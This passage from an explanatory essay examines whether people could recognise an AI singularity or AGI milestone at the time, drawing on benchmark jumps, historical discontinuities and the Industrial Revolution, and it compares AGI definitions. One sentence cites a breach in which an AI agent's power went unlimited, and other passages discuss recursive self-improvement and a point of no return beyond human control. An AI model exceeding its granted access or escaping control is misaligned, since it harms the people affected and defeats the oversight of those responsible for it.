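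Luck can also produce a jump. Developers start training from random numbers, and Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that on some tasks, models of the same size divide into two groups depending on those numbers. Suppose models that learn a skill score 90%, the rest score 10%, and the share that learn it rises from 20% to 80% as models get bigger. The average score then rises smoothly from 26% to 74%. But a company might see a leap from 10% to 90% if it trains only one model at each size, and the largest models are too expensive to train many times.

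Some abrupt changes do happen inside a model. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) traces certain sudden gains to the moment when a model learns which parts of a text to attend to for a given task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the best-known case, in which components called induction heads formed after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Induction heads let a model continue a repeated pattern by looking back at its first occurrence. Over the same period, the model's ability to learn from its input text improved sharply.

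These are narrow skills in mostly small models. If a model learned thousands of them abruptly but at different times, a broad ability built from them could still improve smoothly. The individual jumps are hard to forecast. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites one method that uses small models to predict whether an ability will appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing power. It warns, however, that researchers have found nearly all the internal warning signs only afterwards, by examining saved copies of the models.

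### A leap on one test and a steady index

The most striking jump of 2026 was on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March, it reported a top score of 0.50% among leading models. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September, or 99.9% under disputed test conditions. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index showed hardly any break in trend. It rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for Astra 13 months later. That is about 16 points a year, compared with an average of 14 since September 2024.

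Part of the contrast comes from the percentage scale, which compresses differences near 0% and 100%. Odds, the ratio of success to failure, avoid this. If we treat the ARC scores as success rates, the odds were about 1 to 200 in March, 1 to 2.3 in July and 1.7 to 1 in September. They doubled roughly every three weeks in both periods, which is very fast but shows no sign of a sudden break after March. But three scores from two companies' models are too few to establish a trend, and there are no comparable scores for the years before the test.

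The models may also have acquired a particular skill, such as exploring an environment without instructions, which would barely move the index if few of its benchmarks test it. The ARC scores are therefore good evidence of very rapid progress on one kind of problem, but poor evidence of a jump in general capability. Particular skills could still jump while the index rises smoothly, and some of those jumps could be dangerous.

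### Jumps in earlier technologies

A claim that AI will advance in a sudden jump is easier to judge if one knows how often other technologies have done so. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) tried to find out. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers began with about ninety suggested cases. They looked for measures with historical data, extended each trend from its earlier points, and expressed any departure from the trend in years of progress at the old rate. For example, if a measure had been growing by two units a year and then rose from 600 to 800 in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years.

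They counted discontinuities of at least ten years as substantial and those of at least 100 as large. They called a discontinuity robust if they judged the old trend clear enough to show that the new point lay well outside it. Across 38 trends, they found 63 events that produced 88 substantial discontinuities, 39 of them large. Only ten events produced a discontinuity that was both large and robust, including the Pyramid of Djoser, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables and nuclear weapons.

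About a third of the trends contained at least one such discontinuity. The researchers had looked for trends likely to contain them, so they treat this as a loose upper bound. Separately, *A prior for technological discontinuities* judged 12 of 50 technologies to have had a "big" discontinuity. It then assumed that a third of those would prove large and robust on closer study, which would leave 8% of the 50. By either estimate, large jumps are uncommon but too frequent to rule out in advance.

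Several of the ten have the same structure as the ten-step task. Grace (2020) explains in *Discontinuous progress in history* that passenger ships held the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when the first non-stop flight made the trip about four times as fast. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but their speed didn't count towards this record until they could fly the roughly 1,600 miles. Intercontinental missiles are an even clearer case, because a ballistic missile has to travel extremely fast to get that far. Grace points out that someone watching both rockets and aircraft could have predicted the jump. Steady progress in one measure can therefore make a break in another foreseeable.

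The size of a jump also depends on the trend it is measured against. The *Great Eastern*, a giant Victorian steamship, was about 400 years ahead of a straight-line or exponential trend. But the size of British warships had been growing along a curve closer to a hyperbola, which would have reached infinity in the late 1860s, and the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve. The hyperbolic trend did not continue, and by many measures nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years.

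Grace noticed that discontinuities often came with changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their growth rate, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. A discontinuity might therefore be a sign of faster progress to come, though she calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

The two trends from AI looked smooth. Chess programs showed no discontinuity of more than ten years between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the 2012 program that made neural networks popular for recognising images, was only a few years ahead of its trend, which was based on two years of earlier data. But measuring jumps in years makes them hard to find in a fast-moving field, where even a large gain equals only a few years of progress. Epoch's index has risen by 41 points since GPT-4 appeared in March 2023. If one company had made that entire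 gain overnight, it would have been a jump of about three years at 14 points a year, too small for AI Impacts to count. By the same method, Astra was a month or two ahead of the trend.

### Whether AGI is a milestone

In *AGI is not a milestone*, an AI as Normal Technology essay that the Berkman Klein Center (2025) summarised that May, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor contrast AGI with nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosive power per unit of weight. The essay accepts that building the bomb was a true milestone, because nobody could mistake the explosion and its effects on the war and world politics came quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in five steps that AGI lacks both properties.

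1. Nobody can observe the moment AGI arrives. Definitions based on economic effects describe the world more than the system, definitions based on inner workings are hard to test, and definitions based on benchmarks reward systems for passing tests without being useful.
2. The economic effects will take decades, because firms need new products, trained staff and suitable rules before they can use a technology.
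3. Danger depends on power, meaning what a system can do to its surroundings, as well as on capability. People decide how much power to give it, however capable it is.
4. AGI need not bring recursive self-improvement, which faces bottlenecks of its own and could also come without AGI.
5. So an announcement of AGI gives businesses and governments no reason to act, and people can identify AGI only in retrospect.

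The first step is convincing, and the sorites problem supports it. But a threshold can matter even if nobody sees it, as with the governments that needed three years to act, so the conclusion relies heavily on the second, third and fourth steps.

History supports the second step for the economy as a whole. The step is less convincing for AI companies, which have adopted their own tools quickly. Claude, for example, already writes most of Anthropic's code. Those companies are also where a self-improvement loop would start. A critic could cite the Hugging Face breach against the third step. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer, much as Marcus did, that people had failed to limit the agent's power when they could have. That is fair, but safety then depends on companies reliably limiting that power while they compete. Narayanan and Kapoor expect business incentives, with regulation where necessary,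 to make them do so.

The two concede that they could be wrong about the fourth step. They say recursive self-improvement might be possible and might cause "some discontinuities in impact", and they recommend early-warning systems for it. The strongest arguments for abrupt change concern this possibility.

Yudkowsky has long argued that progress could be abrupt, partly because human brains differ little from those of other apes, yet only humans went to the Moon. Eden quotes Anders Sandberg making the same point, that a tiny increment in problem-solving and coordination "is why we left the other apes in the dust". Yudkowsky also compares self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each fission causes slightly less than one more on average, but grows exponentially if it causes slightly more. A small improvement to an AI could cross a similar threshold. In the analogy, a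 small cause has an enormous effect, but crossing the threshold changes the growth rate, and the reaction grows smoothly at first.

Christiano expects the change to be fast but continuous. His main argument is that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at research, someone will build a slightly worse one, and competing companies will already be using it. Research would then speed up before the most capable system exists. In response to the comparison with apes, he argues that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build technology, so this ability could rise sharply once it became useful, whereas AI developers aim directly at useful abilities. Grace's data partly support him, because jumps were more common in secondary features of a product than in measures of its main purpose, but she left open whether trends become smoother when people put more effort into them.

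Christiano expects change to be continuous but far quicker than the decades of slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor predict. He agrees with them that a sudden jump is unlikely, but shares much of Yudkowsky's view of where the process could lead.

The evidence so far best fits Christiano's view. Epoch's index has risen steadily, and METR found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled while people still led most of the research, which is the kind of early speed-up he predicted. This is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky, because he expects a chain reaction to start when each gain is large enough to cause the next, and Chan and colleagues think AI has not yet reached that point. A better test will come as Claude leads a larger share of Anthropic's research. If Christiano is right, the speed-up should increase along with that share. If progress accelerates sharply only once people have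 almost nothing left to do, Yudkowsky will have been closer to right.

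## Whether people notice while it happens

If AI research speeds up as smoothly as Christiano expects, people living through the change may find it hard to say when it began. The AI theorist Marcus Hutter asked whether anyone would experience an intelligence explosion at all.

### Inside and outside an explosion

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) imagined a society of intelligent programs that live in a simulated world and design ever faster computers to run it. He calls these programs insiders, and the ordinary humans who watch them outsiders.

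He starts from an argument Yudkowsky made in 1996. Suppose computers double in speed after every two years of research, and the researchers are programs running on those computers. After the first doubling they do two years of research in one year, after the second in six months, and so on.

| Period | Time for outsiders | Time for insiders |
|---|---|---|
| First | 24 months | 2 years |
| Second | 12 months | 2 years |
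| Fifth | 6 weeks | 2 years |
| Tenth | about a day and a half | 2 years |

All the periods fit into four years of outside time, however many there are. But the insiders' clocks, surroundings and thoughts speed up together, so each period feels to them like two ordinary years of steady progress. They could discover the acceleration only by looking at the human world outside, which would seem to slow down and almost stop. If the society used its extra computing power to add members instead, no individual would think any faster. Hutter allows that the society as a whole might then become more intelligent, as an ant colony seems cleverer than an ant, but he doubts that this would continue without limit.

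Outsiders would at first see the programs speed up. They could record events and study them in slow motion, falling further behind, until their recording equipment could no longer keep up. After that they could measure only coarse physical properties. Hutter adds that a society short of memory has good reason to compress its data, and that perfectly compressed data look like random noise. The outsiders might therefore mistake what they saw for a curious physical process and not realise that it had anything to do with intelligence.

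All this assumes that the explosion uses a fixed amount of matter. If the programs kept turning more matter into computers, humans would have to compete with them for resources or flee. Everyone would notice that, whatever they thought was causing it.

Hutter therefore asks whether an explosion that neither group experiences has "actually happened". He thinks the answer depends on what intelligence is, and he uses chess to show how much the scale used to measure it matters. Suppose a program's skill I rises steadily from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect play. On the scale 1/(1 − I), it scores 10 when I is 0.9, 1,000 when I is 0.999, and infinity when I reaches 1. The second scale has a mathematical singularity, even though the last improvement in the program's play was tiny. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible.

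A thesis about what machines can do, such as Good's, could be true of Hutter's society even if nobody in it experienced a singularity. Hutter's question is harder for anyone who defines a singularity by how it looks to people. It also concerns a late stage, when AI systems live in a sealed world that speeds up with them. Today's systems don't, because they work on human problems and wait months for training runs. Hutter accepts that outsiders would notice faster thinking, and possibly greater intelligence, up to a certain point. Anthropic's engineers have met a mild form of the outsiders' problem. Once Claude wrote most of the code, reviewing it became the bottleneck, and the engineers noticed this straight away.

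### How far the black hole comparison works

Bostrom told Business Insider in 2026 that we may be unable to know exactly when we cross into the singularity, The Week reports. He compared this to falling into a black hole, where a person would "glide over the hole's event horizon" and lose any chance of returning while everything seemed the same as before.

The comparison with an event horizon works well in one respect. According to EBSCO's reference article, the horizon is a mathematically defined surface, not a physical barrier. A traveller crossing it hits nothing, because the horizon is defined by where light and matter can go afterwards. A point of no return for AI would also be defined by what could happen afterwards, so people couldn't identify it just by looking around at the time.

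The comparison fails in other respects. *A Place at the End of Time* (Silver, 2026) gives the horizon's radius as r = 2GM/c², where M is the black hole's mass, G the gravitational constant and c the speed of light. A traveller who knew the mass could calculate the moment of crossing in advance, but nobody has such an equation for AI. People can also move a point of no return by learning to act faster, whereas the traveller can't move the horizon. Hutter himself points out another difference, which is that his outsiders see the insiders speed up, while distant observers of a black hole see a falling object slow down and freeze at the horizon.

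A traveller falling into the black hole at the centre of our galaxy would have at most about a minute between crossing the horizon and being destroyed, and a small black hole would tear the traveller apart before the crossing. The comparison can therefore explain a brief calm, but decades of calm would need another explanation. Neither Bostrom nor Altman, who used the same image in 2025, says how long the calm should last, so people can use the comparison to excuse a lack of visible change more or less indefinitely.

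Bostrom thinks we can know something about the approach to a singularity. He sees the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, but says that current systems can't keep learning as they work. He compares using one to having a brilliant recruit who is always on their first day in the job.

### What people saw of the Industrial Revolution

The Industrial Revolution is the best historical test, because nearly everyone now regards it as an enormous change. Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, the year James Watt's improved steam engine first went into commercial use. Smith understood a great deal about manufacturing, and he described how ten men could make 48,000 pins a day by dividing up the work. But his best-known passage on steam engines is about a boy who tied a string to a valve so he could go and play. Smith also thought that a country would eventually acquire all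 the wealth that its soil, climate and position allowed, after which wages and profits would be low.

Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population tends to outgrow the food supply, which keeps most people poor. This was a fair description of earlier centuries, but over the next fifty years the population of England and Wales roughly doubled without the famine his theory might suggest. David Ricardo (1817) expected growth to end because farmers would have to use increasingly poor land, food would become more expensive, and rising wages would absorb profits. The historian E. A. Wrigley attributes their pessimism to the fact that both had in mind an economy that got most of its energy and raw materials from the land, a limit that coal was already loosening.

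Ricardo noticed more than the other two. In 1821 he added a chapter on machinery to his book and admitted that he had been wrong to think new machines always benefited workers. He still expected growth to stop, which shows that people can observe parts of a transformation accurately and be wrong about where it is going.

The term "industrial revolution" came into use after the machines did. The earliest known use is in a letter of 1799 by a French envoy, Louis-Guillaume Otto, who applied it to France, although Britain was well ahead. French writers used it more often from the 1820s, and in 1837 the economist Adolphe Blanqui compared Britain's industrial upheaval with France's political one. Friedrich Engels took up the term in 1845. It became standard in English only after Arnold Toynbee lectured on the subject at Oxford in 1881, more than a century after the changes he described had begun.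 *The Historiography of the Industrial Revolution* quotes a historian who called the change "sudden and violent" in 1896.

Accounts written in hindsight were distorted too. *State versus Market in the early historiography of the Industrial Revolution* describes how Edwardian politicians and historians used the past to argue about tariffs. Supporters of free trade stressed how slowly Britain had grown before 1760 and how much it gained once the state withdrew. Their opponents used the same history to argue for protection. Later judgments draw on more evidence than early ones, but they may still be shaped by the aims of the people making them.

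### How fast Britain grew

Nobody in 1800 could look up Britain's growth rate, because nobody regularly calculated national income. Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published the standard estimates in 1962. Knick Harley (1982) then argued that the usual index of industrial output gave far too much weight to cotton, which grew much faster than trades such as building and leather. Nicholas Crafts (1985) recalculated national income as a whole, and together the two revisions considerably lowered the estimated growth rates.

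| Growth per year | Deane and Cole | Crafts |
|---|---|---|
| Total output, 1780–1801 | 2.06% | 1.32% |
| Total output, 1801–1831 | 3.06% | 1.97% |
| Output per person, 1780–1801 | 1.08% | 0.35% |
| Output per person, 1801–1831 | 1.61% | 0.52% |

The average Briton produced about 61% more in 1831 than in 1801 by the older estimate, but only 17% more by Crafts's newer one. A bad harvest could wipe out several years of such slow growth, so if Crafts is right, Malthus and Ricardo had some excuse for not noticing it.

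In a 1982 article, the economic historian Rondo Cameron called the Industrial Revolution a misnomer. *The mythic and etymological origins of "The Industrial Revolution"*, by Katigbak, reports that Cameron found the name "grossly misleading", partly because innovation in machinery was slow and continuous through the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The forum post *Was the Industrial Revolution The Industrial Revolution?* says that the gradualists won the argument some two decades ago, and that historians now accept that the famous inventions emerged gradually in a few tiny sectors.

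Berg and Hudson (1992), in *Rehabilitating the industrial revolution*, argued that national growth rates are a poor measure of what changed during the industrial revolution. The figures rest on records with little information about the work of women and children, and they miss new products and improvements in quality. National averages also hide the regions where change was fastest. Berg and Hudson observed that contemporaries seemed to have little doubt about how big the changes were. They returned to the dispute in *Growth and change* (1994).

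Their point about regions explains how Crafts's low figures and contemporaries' strong impressions could both be right. Suppose a tenth of an economy grows at 5% a year and the rest doesn't grow at all. The whole economy then grows at about 0.5%, close to Crafts's figure for output per person. Someone in a farming county would have seen little change, while Manchester's population roughly quadrupled in fifty years. In 1829 the essayist Thomas Carlyle was writing about "the Mechanical Age". People in the places that were changing fast noticed well before the term "Industrial Revolution" became common, though they couldn't tell how far the change would spread.

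### Why the figures move late

Inventions can also take decades to affect productivity. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Paul David, an economic historian, replied in 1990 that an observer in 1900 could have said much the same about electricity.

Thomas Edison opened his first public power stations in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and only about 3% of homes had electric light. Motors supplied half of factory power by around 1920. Productivity growth in American manufacturing rose by about five percentage points between the 1910s and the 1920s, and David found that the spread of motors could account statistically for roughly half of the increase.

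He attributed the delay to how factories worked. A steam engine turned long shafts that ran through the building, and belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines. Many owners replaced the engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel and changed little else. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor. Engineers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, use lighter single-storey buildings, and repair one machine without stopping the others. Owners whose old factories were still usable had good reason to wait.

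Computers followed a similar course. Intel sold the first commercial microprocessor in 1971, but American labour productivity grew by only about 1.5% a year between 1973 and 1995. Growth averaged nearly 3% a year over the following decade and then slowed again. Solow's remark was accurate when he made it, but computers did raise productivity within ten years.

Believers in a new technology often cite this history when productivity figures are disappointing. The reply is fair, but it could also be used to defend a useless invention, which would have no effect on productivity in its first twenty years either. David's factory shares offer a way to tell the two apart. Somebody in 1900 could have tracked the reorganisation before its results appeared by counting the factories that had given each machine its own motor. The delay need not be as long for AI, since much of it arrives as software and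 AI companies have already rebuilt much of their own work around it.

### Discoveries without an exact date

Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, argued in 1962 that some scientific discoveries have no exact date or single discoverer, and used oxygen as his main example. An economic change looks even harder to date, since it doesn't happen in a laboratory where the people involved write it down.

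The Swedish apothecary Carl Scheele was probably the first to prepare oxygen, but he published only in 1777, after others had announced it. In 1774 the English chemist Joseph Priestley collected the gas from heated mercury oxide and took it for nitrous oxide, which he already knew. The next year he decided it was ordinary air with less than the usual amount of phlogiston, a substance that chemists then thought burning things gave off. The French chemist Antoine Lavoisier at first described it as pure air itself, but by 1777 he described it as a separate gas that made up part of the atmosphere. He also believed that it contained a "principle of acidity" and combined with a heat substance called caloric, neither of which exists.

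Kuhn concluded that discovering a new kind of thing involves recognising both that something is there and what it is, which takes time and often several people. We can say that chemists discovered oxygen in the 1770s, but any choice of an exact day is arbitrary. If discovering oxygen means having some in a jar, anyone who ever bottled air had done it, though the oxygen was impure. If it means having a correct theory of oxygen, even Lavoisier hadn't done it.

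Kuhn made an exception for discoveries that a theory had predicted. Chemists knew from gaps in the periodic table roughly what certain missing elements would be like, so they could recognise them when they found them, and there were few arguments about the dates of discovery. Similarly, if an AI company says in advance what would count as fully automated research, as OpenAI has done, people can check whether and when a system meets the description. If people define the singularity only afterwards, they will probably argue about its date, as they did with oxygen.

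The sociologist Augustine Brannigan (1981) went further, arguing that "discovery" is a status that a scientific community confers on work, often long afterwards. Gregor Mendel presented his experiments on peas in 1865 to answer plant breeders' questions about hybrids. He became the founder of genetics only after 1900, when several botanists reported similar results and faced a possible dispute over priority. Brannigan's account describes well how Mendel got his reputation, but it doesn't show that the community created the facts, since peas inherited their traits in the same way in 1865 as in 1900. A future historian might likewise date the singularity from research that hardly anyone now thinks important, but that wouldn't change what the research had done.

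### A singularity that was over by 1918

In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2010) says the singularity was the industrial era, and that it ended by the close of 1918. He calls this a "semi-crank pet notion" but argues for it rather well. He says that technology grew exponentially and unpredictably, life changed in a profound and disorienting way, old limits of space and time fell, and people embraced their fusion with machines. Markets and bureaucracies, which he counts as vast inhuman systems for processing information, also appeared and kept expanding.

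DeLong (2013), in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*, agrees with Shalizi that the singularity has already happened, and dates it from 1776 to 1914. DeLong, an economic historian, points out that before about 1800 an economy looked much the same at the end of a century as at the beginning, so economic changes "required long exposures to become visible". Since then they have been large enough to dominate a single century's history. If he and Shalizi are right, people can live through a singularity, call it something else, and still expect one in the future.

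The main objection to calling the industrial era a singularity is that Vinge and Good both required greater than human intelligence as the cause, while Shalizi concedes that markets and bureaucracies "are not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence". The era comes closer to meeting von Neumann's criterion, since many human affairs as people had known them did end. Hutter uses the term "phase transition" for a large acceleration that falls short of a singularity, such as the jumps in Hanson's history of growth, and this term fits the industrial era better.

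The end date is also doubtful. DeLong himself treats the change as unfinished, and noted in 2013 that only a tenth of the world's people lived in countries with an average income above $20,000. Shalizi's argument is still useful against anyone who defines a "singularity" only as a rapid and disorienting change in human life, because they would struggle to explain why the industrial era doesn't count.

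### What people can recognise at the time

Whether people notice a change depends partly on how large it is relative to normal variation. Suppose an economy has a known average growth rate, and growth in any single year varies around it with a standard deviation of two percentage points. If the average then rises by Δ points, an observer needs roughly (4/Δ)² years of data before the rise exceeds two standard errors, a common threshold in statistics.

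| Rise in average growth | Example | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | British output per person after 1780 | 64 |
| 1.3 points | US productivity, if 2025's rate lasts | 9 or 10 |
| 7 points | World output, if it reaches Nadella's 10% | 1 |

An observer in 1780 with perfect national accounts would have waited until about 1844 to be confident of a lasting change, while a jump to 10% world growth would be obvious within a year or so of starting. The same variation would not suit all three cases exactly, and real booms last several years, which makes a lasting change harder to pick out. Both problems hardly matter here because the differences between the cases are so large.

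People can therefore recognise a large change in something they already measure, especially if someone has fixed the threshold beforehand. They can also recognise an event described in advance, such as an AI system building a better successor without human help. Those closest to the work will usually know first. People in cotton towns knew before the rest of Britain, and staff at AI companies may know before economists do. But those staff also have the most to gain from saying so, and they can mistake a local boom for a general one.

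The start of a slow acceleration is much harder to recognise, because it looks like ordinary good years. An intelligence explosion could begin this way. People also recognise the importance of a particular invention late, once they have reorganised their work around it or failed to. They can recognise a prediction horizon of the kind Vinge described only as forecasts fail.

A point of no return may be the hardest milestone to notice. Governments that had not worked out in advance where it lay would find it only by trying to stop and failing, and even then some would blame the failure on a lack of effort.

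## How capability milestones are defined

A milestone is easier to recognise when it happens if someone has described it in advance, but only if other people can check whether a system meets the description. Nobody can check "AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks" until someone chooses the tasks, sets the level a system must reach, says what counts as evidence and decides who judges it. The resulting test gives evidence about performance on those tasks under those conditions, whereas people want to make a claim about intelligence in general.

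### How tests fail

IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s who appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof but was reacting to people's body language. The test therefore measured something much narrower than arithmetic. Tests can also underestimate ability, as when a capable test taker does badly because the procedure is unfamiliar.

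In *The Advent of Technological Singularity* (2019), Lara, Lizcano and colleagues claimed to measure objectively how close the singularity was, and arrived at 83%. They listed nine traits of general intelligence, such as creativity and proactivity, and gave each a starting probability of 50%. They then raised the probabilities using seven achievements, most of them victories in games such as chess, Go and poker. The 83% is the average over the nine traits, and it depends on probabilities they chose themselves. Two traits for which they had no evidence stayed at 50%, so a world without any AI would have scored 50% by this method.

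A test also loses much of its value once developers optimise for it. Head Topics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark* notes that laboratories use standard evaluations to train and tune their models. A high score may therefore reflect preparation more than ability. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, running inside software hand-written for a known puzzle game, scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Developers can also raise a score without changing the model, by repeating a test under different conditions until the number improves. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, call this "benchmaxxing", according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

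Even an honest result on a good test can be ambiguous if the conditions, such as the required success rate, aren't specified. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a commentary published on a Chinese business site, reports that a leading model can work alone on tasks of about 12 hours if it only has to succeed half the time, but on tasks of only 70 minutes if it has to succeed 80% of the time. Whether "AI can do a day's work" is true therefore depends on a success rate that the claim doesn't state.

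The computer scientist Andrew Ng proposed a test that is hard for developers to prepare for in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026). In this "Turing-AGI Test", a judge gives the AI a computer with internet access and several days of work tasks that are not revealed beforehand. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person. However, the result depends on the judge, so an AI that passes with one may fail with another.

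Tests like these are often better at ruling AGI out than at confirming it. The forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* gives the example of hangman, which OpenAI's o4-mini couldn't play. The post treats this failure as a sign that the model was far from AGI, but says that a later model wouldn't become AGI just by learning the game. That last point is plainly right, but whether the failure shows that a model is far from AGI depends on how AGI is defined, because a system that matches people at most tasks can still fail at a few easy ones.

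### The main definitions compared

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, instead uses the abilities of a well-educated adult as the standard. Google DeepMind has published two frameworks, and the forecasting site Metaculus has written detailed rules for two questions about when AGI will arrive.

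| Definition | Range of tasks | Level required | Evidence | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game, 1950 | Anything people can discuss in writing | Passing for a person | A conversation | The questioner |
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | Most economically valuable work | Better than people, with little supervision | Not stated | Not stated |
| DeepMind's Levels of AGI, 2023 | Most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills | Five levels | Tests still to be chosen | Not stated |
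| DeepMind's framework, 2026 | Ten mental abilities | No single pass mark | Comparison with a sample of adults | Researchers who run the tests |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Ten mental abilities | A well-educated adult | Tests of each ability | Researchers who run the tests |
| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI | Four tasks | A fixed mark for each | A public demonstration | Metaculus |
| Metaculus, "general" AI | Four harder tasks, one with a robot | A fixed mark for each | A public demonstration | Metaculus |

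Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that the charter has two requirements, breadth and autonomy. The charter doesn't specify how to count "most" work. Counting by hours gives a different answer from counting by wages, and either way a large share of paid work is physical. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) recalls that OpenAI and its investor Microsoft once agreed on a much clearer measure, $100 billion in profit. But a company could earn that much from a narrow product, and a general system that its makers gave away would never qualify. Hanna and Bender argue that definitions of AGI mostly suit the financial arrangements of the people who write them. This is a reason to ask who chose a definition, though a definition can be useful whatever its author's motives.

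DeepMind's Levels of AGI separates how many tasks a system can do from how well it does them. An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person. A "competent" one matches at least the median skilled adult, an "expert" one the top 10% and a "virtuoso" one the top 1%, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. In 2023 DeepMind's researchers rated ChatGPT as emerging AGI. This scale is more informative than a yes or no, but a single level is still misleading if a system writes like an expert and has a very poor memory. The 2026 framework avoids this problem by giving a separate result for each ability, but it can't be used to decide whether a system is AGI without a rule for combining the results.

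Hendrycks and colleagues combine ten broad abilities, worth 10 points each, into a single score. They based the ten on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that underlies most modern intelligence tests.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
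| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving what it knows | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total is less useful than the rows above it. A system with full marks everywhere except long-term memory would score 90 out of 100, yet it would forget each day's work by the next morning. The theory also comes from testing people, and people who are strong in one ability tend to be strong in others, so a vocabulary test is a fair guide to how well someone reasons. AI systems don't have to follow that pattern, so the same test may be a poor guide to what else a machine can do.

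The Metaculus rules leave the least to interpretation. For "weakly general" AI, a single system must:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a former contest for chatbots;
- score 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences where working out what a pronoun refers to takes common sense;
- do better than three-quarters of American students on the mathematics part of the SAT, a college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten such exams;
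- explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

The rules for the harder question require a machine to pass a two-hour Turing test with judges trying to expose it, assemble a detailed model car from instructions, and score highly on exam questions and programming problems.

Detailed rules like these are easy to apply at first, but they become outdated. The Loebner Prize no longer exists, and today's models have probably been trained on far more than ten SAT papers, so a highly capable model could fail for that reason alone. Developers could also build a system around the four tasks that would meet the rules without being able to do much else.

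### Passing the Turing test

Alan Turing's imitation game was the best-known test of machine intelligence for decades. A questioner exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and has to work out which is which. Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran this game with 284 students and people recruited online, and reported the results in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). In each of the 1,023 games, a judge talked to a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was human. Jones and Bergen had registered their plan in advance. They told some models to adopt the persona of a shy young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

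| Program | How often judges chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with the persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with the persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without it | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without it | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o without the persona | 21% |

Jones and Bergen tested whether judges picked each program as the human more or less than 50% of the time, the rate expected if they couldn't tell the difference. Judges picked GPT-4.5 with the persona significantly more often than they picked the real people.

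The result settled little, partly because GPT-4.5 scored 73% when told to adopt a persona and 36% without one. The persona gave the model a better idea of whom to imitate, which probably included knowing less and making less effort, but didn't make it more intelligent. ELIZA, which mostly turns people's own statements back into questions, also scored slightly higher than GPT-4o, though nobody believes it is more intelligent.

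The pass mark was also open to dispute. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 would have passed by Turing's figure, which required judges to be wrong only 30% of the time, but it failed by the 50% standard. Many judges also spent their five minutes on small talk, which a program can manage without planning or learning a new skill. The longer and more hostile test in the second Metaculus question would correct much of this. Jones and Bergen did establish that people can't reliably spot a well-instructed chatbot in a short conversation, which matters for fraud regardless of whether the chatbot is intelligent.

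### Applying the definitions to GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Huang made his declaration three days later. The AGI Society, which represents researchers in the field, pointed out that neither man had specified a definition or test. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares the published evidence on Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed, from Turing's game to a robot that makes coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and finds that none of these tests is generally accepted.

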